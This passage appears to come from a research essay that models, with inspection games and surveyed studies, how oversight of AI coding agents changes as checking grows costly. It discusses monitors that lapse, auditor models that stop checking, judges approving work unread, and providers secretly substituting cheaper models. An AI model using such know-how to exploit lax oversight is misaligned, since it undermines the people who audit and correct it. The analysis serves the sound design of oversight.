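Evidence on whether λ stays the same is mixed. Haile and colleagues note that most researchers estimate a new λ for each version of a game. A single distribution of errors explained how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people each gain by slightly undercutting the other's claim. However, a single distribution failed a formal test in auctions and predicted poorly across a varied set of games. Several studies found that the best-fitting λ changed as players gained experience.

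*Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) offers a counterexample. People made forecasts from partly revealed sets of red and green cards, and λ hardly varied with how they were paid or what feedback they got. But the forecasting task was always the same, and λ may depend on how hard a task is.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each model on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with noisy choice, risk aversion and very shallow reasoning scored 82% with the same parameters in every game. Letting a neural network set the noise separately for each game raised the score to 96%. People chose less precisely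 and took longer in more complex games.

These results don't transfer directly to inspection, because Zhu and colleagues included only games with at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, which the inspection game lacks, and gave participants no feedback between games. Still, a developer's λ for one-line fixes is probably a poor guide to her λ for a change to forty files.

The size of the stakes raises a similar problem. Under the logit formula, multiplying all payoffs by ten should move behaviour much closer to the fully rational prediction. But Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices became no less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A rule based on the ratio of payoffs, like Luce's, fits that result better because multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change the ratios.

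We can test QRE without estimating λ. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, derive inequalities that choices must satisfy whatever the shape of the errors, as long as that shape stays the same across games. With two options, as in an inspection experiment, the check rate must never fall from one treatment to another as qD − c, the average gain from a check at the observed violation rate, rises.

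Rauhut and Junker's inspectors inspected more often when they gained more from it, as QRE predicts. Going by the midpoints of the reported ranges, the average gain from inspecting was about −1.1, −0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points in the four conditions, and inspection rates were about 36%, 49%, 52% and 59%. But citizens who lost about 7 points per theft stole 48% of the time, while those who lost about 4 stole 40% of the time, which is the opposite of what QRE predicts. These theft rates come from different groups of people who faced the penalties in a different order, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that QRE describes the inspectors better than the thieves.

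### Risk and loss aversion

In a mixed equilibrium, an overseer's risk aversion doesn't change how she responds to the cost of checking. It gives her an extra reason to check, because accepting an action unread is a gamble. But the agent's payoffs determine her check rate, and her risk aversion affects only the violation rate.

Suppose the developer has B = 40 and counts every loss double. At c = 4, the fully rational violation rate falls from 40% to 25%, but she still checks 25% of the time. If the agent also counted losses double, she would check 14% of the time. In both cases, her checking rate stays the same as the cost rises, until she stops checking altogether.

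Loss aversion matters more when combined with noise. With λ = 1 for both sides, a developer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains checks 76% of the time at c = 1, 52% at c = 4 and 20% at c = 8, compared with 66%, 40% and 13% without loss aversion, so checking is more frequent but still falls as c rises. Haile and colleagues mention a matching-pennies experiment that fits this combined account. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with standard errors there but could fit the data after adding risk aversion.

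An experimenter can largely remove this complication by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize instead of money. Under expected utility theory, someone who wants the prize should maximise the chance of winning it, however much she dislikes risk. If people still checked less as checking became more expensive, risk aversion would not explain why.

### Thinking only a step or two ahead

Level-k models drop QRE's assumption that each player correctly anticipates the other's errors. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level gives the best reply to the level just below. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels.

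In the inspection game, a level-1 developer expects the agent to violate half the time, so she checks whenever c is below 5. A level-1 agent expects the developer to check half the time and complies, because it would lose 1 on average by violating. A level-2 developer expects the agent to comply, so she never checks.

A level-3 developer behaves more strangely, checking when c is between 5 and 10 but not when it is lower. In that range, a level-2 agent violates because it expects a level-1 developer not to check, and the level-3 developer checks because she anticipates the violation. If half of developers were at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, the check rate would be 50% at costs below 5, 20% between 5 and 10, and zero above 10.

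Level-k fits one-shot matching pennies well. When the prize for a match on heads rose to 320 cents, a level-1 matcher would always choose heads, and 96% of matchers did. A level-2 opponent would always choose tails, and 84% of opponents did. Level-k is less convincing over many rounds, because an overseer who learns what the agent did has no reason to keep expecting violations half the time.

Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 would change nothing in this model, since the level-1 agent already complies at a penalty of 3. But raising a penalty can matter when it starts low. A level-1 citizen would steal under Rauhut and Junker's light penalty but not under their heavy one, so a level-2 inspector would inspect less under the heavy penalty. Level-k can explain why both theft and inspection fell, so the result doesn't favour QRE over level-k.

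Cognitive hierarchy is also a special case of one version of QRE. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer show this in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, using a version in which precision can differ between players and each player can underestimate how precise the others are.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same number separates these models more cleanly, because level-k and cognitive hierarchy predict no change in behaviour, while logit QRE predicts fewer mistakes as payoffs increase. In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2026) recruited about 1,700 people in 2020 and 2026. Each person made one choice in a game where points were chances to win a prize of either $2.50 or $22. The researchers matched people so that one player's prize could change while the other player's behaviour stayed fixed.

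A larger prize led fewer people to choose an option that was worse whatever the opponent did. Their share fell by 13 percentage points in a simpler game and 5 in a more complex one. The larger prize also raised the share choosing the fully rational option by 20 points in the simpler game, but didn't change it in the complex one. People with the larger prize took over 40% longer to decide.

This is evidence against a fixed level of reasoning, and it supports the idea that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes are expensive. It is also a problem for ordinary QRE. People's choices followed the payoffs implied by their own stated beliefs much more closely than the payoffs implied by what their opponents actually did. Their beliefs also changed with the size of their own prize, even though their opponents' behaviour hadn't changed. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that higher stakes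 both reduce mistakes and make people think harder.

Wrong beliefs could make a developer more sensitive to the cost of checking, c. If she doesn't realise that the agent will violate more when c rises, she cuts back on checking as sharply as she would with a machine whose error rate is fixed.

Experiments could also tell the models apart by changing how people state their choices. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studies a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to end it. It compares asking people for a full plan in advance with asking them at each turn, and finds that QRE and a dynamic form of cognitive hierarchy make different predictions about how much the method of asking changes people's choices. An inspection experiment could compare developers in the same way, with some writing a checking rule in advance and others deciding case by case.

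### Choosing how closely to look

In models of rational inattention, people make mistakes because paying attention is costly. The developer chooses how closely to examine each change, from not at all to thoroughly, and then accepts or rejects it. In the most common version, the Shannon model, examining a change costs κ per unit of expected reduction in her uncertainty, measured by Claude Shannon's formula for information.

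This model produces a form of logit choice. If accepting a particular change would earn her u, she accepts it with probability

P₀e^(u/κ) / (P₀e^(u/κ) + 1 − P₀)

where P₀ is how often she accepts changes overall. When P₀ is one half, this is the ordinary logit formula with λ = 1/κ. So someone who looked only at her choices might attribute them to random error, when she had actually decided how much attention each decision deserved.

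Suppose that B = 40, D = 10 and the agent is a machine that is wrong 30% of the time. The developer catches 79% of the bad changes when κ = 4 and 46% when κ = 6. When κ is above about 8.3, she accepts everything without looking. The share she catches falls gradually, even though she is fully rational and every change comes from the same machine.

The decline disappears if the agent is strategic and always picks its better option. Such an agent is willing to mix complying and violating only if the person checking catches 25% of violations, so her catch rate stays at 25% as κ rises from 4 to 10, while the violation rate rises from 11% to 43%.

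The agent's precision matters in the same way under QRE. If the agent's λ is 10 and the developer's is still 1, the check rate falls only from 34% at c = 1 to 23% at c = 8, instead of from 66% to 13%. A precise agent responds sharply to small changes in checking, which moves even a noisy developer's check rate towards 25%. An AI trained to respond closely to its incentives could therefore produce a much flatter curve than the human thieves did in laboratory experiments.

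In an experiment at Hamburg University, 238 people played a game that tests whether attention responds to another player's incentives. A seller offered a product worth 100 or 50 points at a price of 50 or 25. The buyer saw the price, but had to add up 20 numbers to learn the value. In one version, sellers got nothing if the buyer rejected the offer, and in the other they got 20 points. The buyer's payoffs and task were the same in both versions.

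Sellers with the better fallback charged the high price for low-value products 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Buyers expected a rise of about that size and seem to have looked more carefully. At the high price, they wrongly accepted 13.7% of low-value products instead of 18.2%, and wrongly rejected 17.8% of high-value products instead of 23.4%.

The Shannon model predicts the opposite for those wrong rejections. In that model, a buyer rejects when the probability of high value falls to a threshold that depends on the buyer's payoffs and on κ, but not on how common low-value products are. When low-value products become more common, buyers should reach that threshold more often and so reject more high-value products by mistake. The results fit better with models in which the effort of examining a product depends on what the buyer does, such as adding up the numbers, rather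 than on how uncertain the buyer was beforehand.

The fall in wrong acceptances was not statistically significant, and after allowing for repeated choices by the same person, the fall in both kinds of mistake combined was significant only at the 10% level. Buyers also rejected so many high-priced offers that their choices made sense only if they disliked accepting unfair ones. The experiment changed the seller's reason to cheat, not the effort of checking, so it suggests that people look harder when cheating is more likely but doesn't measure how often they check as checking takes more effort.

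### Curiosity and blame

People may also check because they like to know. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, asked people to choose a number close to both an unknown value and another person's choice. Everyone saw the same rough estimate of the value and could pay for a more precise private one. In another version, the other person's choice didn't matter.

In both versions, many people bought about the right amount of information, but another large group bought too much and lost money as a result. This persisted as people gained experience. Since it also happened when people were on their own, trying to outguess the other player can't fully explain it.

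People in the two-player version also relied too heavily on the private estimate once they had it. Szkup and Trevino report that QRE, level-k reasoning, regret aversion and overconfidence can't explain this over-reliance, which persisted when the opponent was a computer playing the equilibrium strategy. The over-reliance hardly affected earnings, but overbuying did, and overbuying is the closer parallel to paying for too many checks.

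If developers like knowing what a change contains, they may check less as checking becomes more expensive, even if everyone is otherwise fully rational. Suppose the values they place on knowing are spread evenly from 0 to 4. At c = 1, the 75% who value knowing at more than 1 check even if the agent never violates. That is more than enough to deter it, so it complies. At c = 2, 50% check for this reason. Once c passes 3, fewer than 25% would check for this reason alone, which is too few to deter the agent. It starts to violate, and the check rate stays at 25% until c reaches 13.

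Curiosity and QRE therefore both predict a lot of checking at low costs, but their predictions differ at high costs. At c = 8, the curious population checks 25% of the time, while QRE with λ = 1 predicts 13%.

Fear of blame has a similar effect. If a developer's manager blames her for accepting a bad change unread, she suffers more than D from it. If her manager expects her to open every file, she gains something from a check whatever it finds. To distinguish curiosity from blame, an experimenter could hide from everyone else whether a person had looked. People should then check less often out of fear of blame but continue to check out of curiosity. Letting people pay to look after they can no longer change their decision would measure curiosity more directly.

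### Slow learning

A fall in the check rate could also be temporary. The developer notices at once when the cost of a check goes up, but it may take many changes before she notices that the agent has begun to violate more often. She would cut back sharply on checks at first and then return towards her old rate.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models inspectors and citizens who learn by copying more successful peers, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the mixed equilibrium, so the average inspection rate would look flat over a long experiment but might look high or low in a short one.

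Small populations behave differently because chance can wipe out one of the strategies. If every inspector happens to stop inspecting, there are no active inspectors left to copy, and inspection never returns. In this version, severe penalties do suppress crime, as do penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Crime is most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

The result most relevant to c is for a few inspectors facing many citizens, where inspectors switch strategies much faster than citizens do. If the initial crime rate is above c/D, all the inspectors end up inspecting and crime dies out, but if it is below c/D, they all stop and crime takes over. With D = 10 and an initial violation rate of 30%, everyone would end up checking when c is below 3 and nobody would when c is above 3. If the initial rate varied between groups, average checking would fall gradually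 as c rises.

That permanent collapse happens only if nobody ever retries an abandoned option. Real developers sometimes open a file for no particular reason, and if violations had become common, that would be enough to get them checking again. Slow learning therefore predicts that the response to c will fade in a long experiment where people occasionally retry abandoned options. QRE can also predict some fading if people become more precise with practice, so an experimenter would need to record whether each person's expected violation rate moved closer to the real one as the response faded.

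### Changes that would separate the accounts

Raising c alone would show whether the check rate falls, but not why. An experimenter could also raise the agent's penalty f, multiply all monetary payoffs by ten, or replace the agent with a machine that violates at a fixed rate known to the overseer. The table gives the predicted check rates in the running example, starting from a cost below D and a penalty of 3. For rational inattention, raising c means raising κ. The agent in that model chooses without error, and the check rate is the share of violations the overseer catches.

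| Account | Raise c | Raise f | Multiply all payoffs by ten | Fixed-rate machine, as c rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational, with or without loss aversion | Flat, then drops to zero | Falls | No change | All, then none |
| Logit QRE | Falls gradually, less so if the agent is precise | Falls | Moves towards 25% | Falls more steeply than with a strategic agent |
| Level-k | Changes in steps, with the first at c = D/2 | No change | No change | All, then none |
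| Rational inattention | Flat | Falls | No change | Falls gradually to zero |
| Curiosity that varies between people | Falls to 25%, then flat | Falls, unless curiosity alone deters the agent | Falls to 25% if it was higher | Falls gradually |
| Slow learning | Falls, then recovers | Falls after a delay | No lasting change | Settles at all or none |

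## How should checking be arranged when it becomes expensive?

When checking becomes more expensive for its developers, a company has to respond before anyone knows which of these accounts is right. It could set a rate of random checks in advance, make checks less expensive, raise the agent's penalty, or pay developers for the faults they find.

Suppose again that D = 10, g = 1 and f = 3, and that the cost of a check has risen to c = 8. Each cell below gives the check rate, the violation rate, and the average loss per change from harm and checks together. In the last column, λ = 1 for both sides, except that a developer who fixes her check rate in advance keeps to it exactly.

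| Measure | Fully rational, neither side commits | Fully rational, overseer commits | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 25%, q = 80%, loss 8 | p just over 25%, q = 0, loss 2 | p = 13%, q = 61%, loss 6.4 |
| Fix the check rate in advance | Same as the next column | Already in place | p = 44%, q = 32%, loss 5.3 |
| Halve the cost of a check | p = 25%, q = 40%, loss 4 | p just over 25%, q = 0, loss 1 | p = 40%, q = 36%, loss 3.7 |
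| Triple the agent's penalty | p = 10%, q = 80%, loss 8 | p just over 10%, q = 0, loss 0.8 | p = 8%, q = 55%, loss 5.7 |
| Pay 10 for each fault found | p = 25%, q = 40%, loss 5 | No change, loss 2 | p = 38%, q = 38%, loss 5.4 |

The losses leave out the payments for faults, which only move money from the company to the developer.

If everyone is fully rational and nobody has committed, the company should fix the check rate rather than raise the penalty. Once the rate is fixed, raising the penalty becomes the most useful of the other three measures. If both sides are noisy, cheaper checks help most. This ranking partly reflects the sizes of the changes, since tripling a penalty may be much easier than halving the cost of a check. But in the QRE column, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to help as much as halving the cost does.

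The best rate to fix also depends on the model. A rate just over 25% stops a fully rational agent, but a noisy agent facing that rate still violates about half the time, so the company would do better to fix 44%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies under the cautious assumption that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, but leaves open what to do when checks are noisy or partial.

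Fixing the checking rate and raising the penalty save much more together than separately. In the QRE column, fixing the rate saves 1.1 per change and tripling the penalty saves 0.7, but doing both saves 3.2. The best fixed rate is then 31%, and the agent violates 11% of the time. Without a fixed rate, the developer responds to the heavier penalty by checking only 8% of changes, which removes most of the penalty's deterrent effect.

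Paying the developer for each fault she finds gives her more reason to check but doesn't lower the cost of checking, so it helps less than halving that cost. If she has committed to a rate that deters every violation, she finds no faults and never collects the payment. A payment above 30 per fault could even give her a reason to allow violations. Counting only harm, checks and payments, she would do better to announce a checking rate just below 25%, let the agent violate every time, and collect on almost a quarter of the changes.

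When real faults are rare, the company can reward careful checking by planting faults and paying the developer for each one she finds. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Rahman (2012) showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring is costly. Suppose the company randomly selects just over 25% of changes for checking and plants a fault in one-tenth of them. A payment slightly above 80 for each planted fault found would, on average, cover the developer's cost of 8 per check. She would earn nothing by approving changes unread, whereas some participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment could earn a bonus by copying the AI's answer.

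### Training an auditor alongside the agent

The company could also have another AI do the checking and choose its rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* tests this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, answers a programming problem with code or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, reads the code and either writes a one-line test that should fail if the code has a bug, or writes nothing.

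The experiment is based on the inspection game. Two models that keep learning from each other may not settle at the game's equilibrium, so the experiment keeps changing the rewards. A controller picks one of eight reward schemes, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and scores both on problems kept out of training. It repeats this 80 times, favouring schemes that have recently scored well. A correct answer scores 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined problem 0.1 and a missed error −1.

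Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all samples in the run with changing rewards. They ended at about 60–62% in three other runs, two that kept the rewards fixed and one that trained only the solver.

In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the auditor's check rate fell to 0.3% partway through training. The paper attributes this to the inspection problem, meaning that auditing earned less reward as the solver improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to the held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training.

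The reward scheme may be another cause. An auditor that stayed silent earned 0.05 if the code was correct and nothing if it had a bug. An auditor that wrote a test earned 1 if the test exposed a bug, but lost 0.15 if it missed one and 1 if it failed correct code. Suppose 60% of programs had bugs, and the auditor's tests exposed 20% of those and wrongly failed 10% of the correct programs. The auditor would then earn an average of 0.008 by testing and 0.02 by staying silent. An auditor that is bad at finding bugs may therefore stop testing even when most programs have them.

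The successful run isn't strong evidence that the right rewards keep an auditor working. The solver's errors fell largely because it learned to decline problems, and the auditor caught fewer bugs than under one of the fixed schemes. The solver did tend to decline problems it was more likely to get wrong. When the experimenters forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it got 86% of them wrong, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem.

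On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the same solver gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one of the solvers trained with fixed rewards. But it declined to answer so many that it solved fewer problems overall, and its total score was lower than the original model's. Each variant had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

In these experiments, a model rather than a human decides whether to check. The designers can offset a higher auditing cost by changing the auditor's rewards, but they can influence a tired developer less directly. A human could serve as the judge in a protocol that the paper proposes but doesn't test. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random selection happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are fixed, and neither model is told the result, so neither can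 change its behavior in response.

This protocol relies on the judge actually reviewing the answers they receive. Suppose the auditor passes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge receives a random 5%. A careful judge would find about 5 errors, and multiplying by 20 gives the correct total of about 100. If checking became more expensive and the judge approved half of the answers unread, the estimate would fall to about 50. The solver would also face half the intended risk of getting caught, while the records would still show a 5% review rate.

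### Contracts that pay for inspection results

The agent in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* is a company that sells answers from language models and might secretly use a cheaper model than it should. The customer first sees a rough signal for free, such as the length of the answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection. The contract sets when she will inspect and what she will pay after each result. She can withhold payment but can't impose a fine.

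In an example from the paper, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. An inspection costs her 1 and reveals which model the provider used. If she always inspects and pays 1 for the good model, she is left with

2 − 1 − 1 = 0

She can do better by inspecting at random. If she inspects 10% of the time and pays 10 whenever she finds the good model, the provider still expects to earn 1 by using it, but her inspections cost 0.1 on average, so she keeps 0.9. If she inspects 1% of the time and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. In general, if she inspects with probability p and pays 1/p, she keeps 1 − p.

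She can always improve on such a contract by inspecting less often and paying more, but if she never inspects, the provider has no reason to use the good model. There is therefore no best contract, only a series of contracts that get closer to 1. In the developer's game, the fixed penalty f prevented this. If the developer could raise f without limit, the inspection rate needed to deter the agent would also shrink towards zero.

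The paper proves that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists:

- The customer can commit to payments but not to an inspection rate. She will inspect at random only if she is indifferent, so in the example she must pay 1 more for work she doesn't inspect than for work that passes.
- The payment after an inspection can't be larger than the payment without one. This suits cases where an inspection mostly reveals problems, such as security flaws in code.

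Under either restriction, the customer in the example goes back to inspecting every time and keeps nothing. Under the first, inspecting with probability p costs her 1 + 1/p in payments and inspections. Under the second, it costs her 1/p + p. Both costs are lowest, at 2, when p = 1. Random inspection never does worse than a fixed rule under either restriction, and in other cases it does strictly better.

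This analysis assumes that the customer and the provider are fully rational, and the cheapest contracts leave little room for mistakes. If the provider expects a 10% inspection rate but the customer inspects only 9% of the time, the expected payment falls from 1 to 0.9. That is less than the good model costs to run, so the provider would have done better with the bad model. Without commitment, a customer who chose by the logit rule would inspect half the time when indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, whatever rate the contract needed.

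Even a committed, fully rational customer may inspect less as inspections become more expensive, because she can use the first signal to choose which work to inspect. The paper calculates the best contracts for a coding task using test results from six OpenAI models. The customer runs two initial tests and can then run eight more. Under the best contract, when the extra tests are cheap, she runs them if the code passed both initial tests. At a higher cost, she runs them only if the code failed both, and at a still higher cost she never runs them. A good model's code should fail both initial tests less often than it passes both, so the check rate again falls in steps as the cost rises.

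### When is it safe for the agent to stop asking?

The agents discussed so far had no say in whether anyone checked them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets an agent either act alone or ask a human, who simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee.

They prove that if the agent benefits from acting alone at a point where it used to ask, the switch can't make the human worse off. This requires two conditions:

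- The players' incentives must fit a single shared function. Whenever one player changes policy, that player's value and the shared function must change by the same amount. Games with this property are called potential games.
- Apart from that shared function, the human mustn't benefit from the agent asking more often.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward.

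The developer's inspection game fails the first condition. Suppose the agent complies and the developer doesn't check. The agent gains g by violating, the developer then gains D − c by checking, the agent gains f by complying again, and the developer gains c by stopping her checks. They are then back where they started, with total gains of g + D + f = 14. In a potential game, the gains around such a loop must add up to zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that gains from unchecked violations.

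Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ slightly from a common reward, by up to κ per step. The switch can then lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of their experiments.

The main theorem holds for any fixed policy the human follows, so she doesn't have to be rational. But if she rarely checks, it guarantees very little. Suppose an unsafe action costs both players 50, asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each, and a particular action has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The players lose 0.5 on average if the agent acts alone and the human trusts it, but only 0.2 if it asks and she oversees. However, asking is worthwhile only if she oversees more than 20% of the time. If overseeing becomes more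 expensive and her rate falls below that, the agent is right to stop asking, and stopping doesn't harm her, but they still lose 0.5 on average instead of 0.2.

A cooperative agent could make checking fall faster as it becomes more expensive. When the human oversees less, the agent asks less, which gives the human less reason to oversee. In the inspection game, by contrast, less checking leads to more violations, so the developer has more reason to check.

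A second theorem applies when the human and the agent share rewards and some pair of policies avoids unsafe actions entirely. Of the pairs that do so, the one with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight alone without risking an unsafe action. A noisy human generally can't meet this standard, because she will sometimes trust the agent when she should oversee it.

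Overman and Bayati tested the idea with language models playing both the agent and the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, while the model playing the human oversaw at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones. Two models trained on the same reward can therefore learn when to check, but this is little evidence of how a person who finds checking tedious would behave.

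*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information for both the human and the agent. For example, a coding agent may have found a hidden bug that a non-technical manager can't see, while the agent doesn't know how much she cares about reliability. They still share a goal. Suppose a sound change is worth 430 to her, a buggy one is worth −840, and she thinks 30% of changes are buggy. Accepting a change is then worth 49 to her on average.

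Tong calls a manager myopic if she weighs her options perfectly but infers nothing from the fact that the agent asked. She accepts the change even when the agent asks. The agent expects this, so it doesn't ask, which would cost it 100, and the buggy change goes through. She oversees only if she thinks the probability of a bug is above (430 + c)/1,270, where c is the cost of overseeing. This threshold is 34% when overseeing is free and 65% when it costs 400. More expensive oversight therefore widens the range of bug probabilities at which the agent knows about the harm and the manager lets it happen.

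If both know that the agent asks only when it has found a bug, her initial 30% estimate no longer matters. An agent that has found a bug should ask if the probability that she cares about reliability is above 100/(840 − c), where c is the cost of overseeing. This threshold is 12% when overseeing is free and 23% when it costs 400. Acting without asking is best for both of them if the change is sound or if the probability is below the threshold.

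This result assumes that a manager who cares about reliability acts on every question. Suppose instead that such a manager acts on only some questions, and that the agent thinks there is a 50% chance its manager cares. When overseeing is free, asking is worthwhile if a manager who cares acts on more than 24% of questions. When overseeing costs 400, she has to act on more than 45%, although a noisy manager would act on fewer as the cost rose.

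A myopic manager may also learn from experience, either by seeing enough failures to become suspicious or by being asked often enough to understand what the agent's questions mean. But when overseeing costs 400, moving her from 30% to the point where she would oversee takes about eight times as much evidence, measured in log odds, as when overseeing is free. Tong suggests limiting the number of questions so that each one is informative, which is the opposite of sending a developer hundreds of permission prompts in a session.
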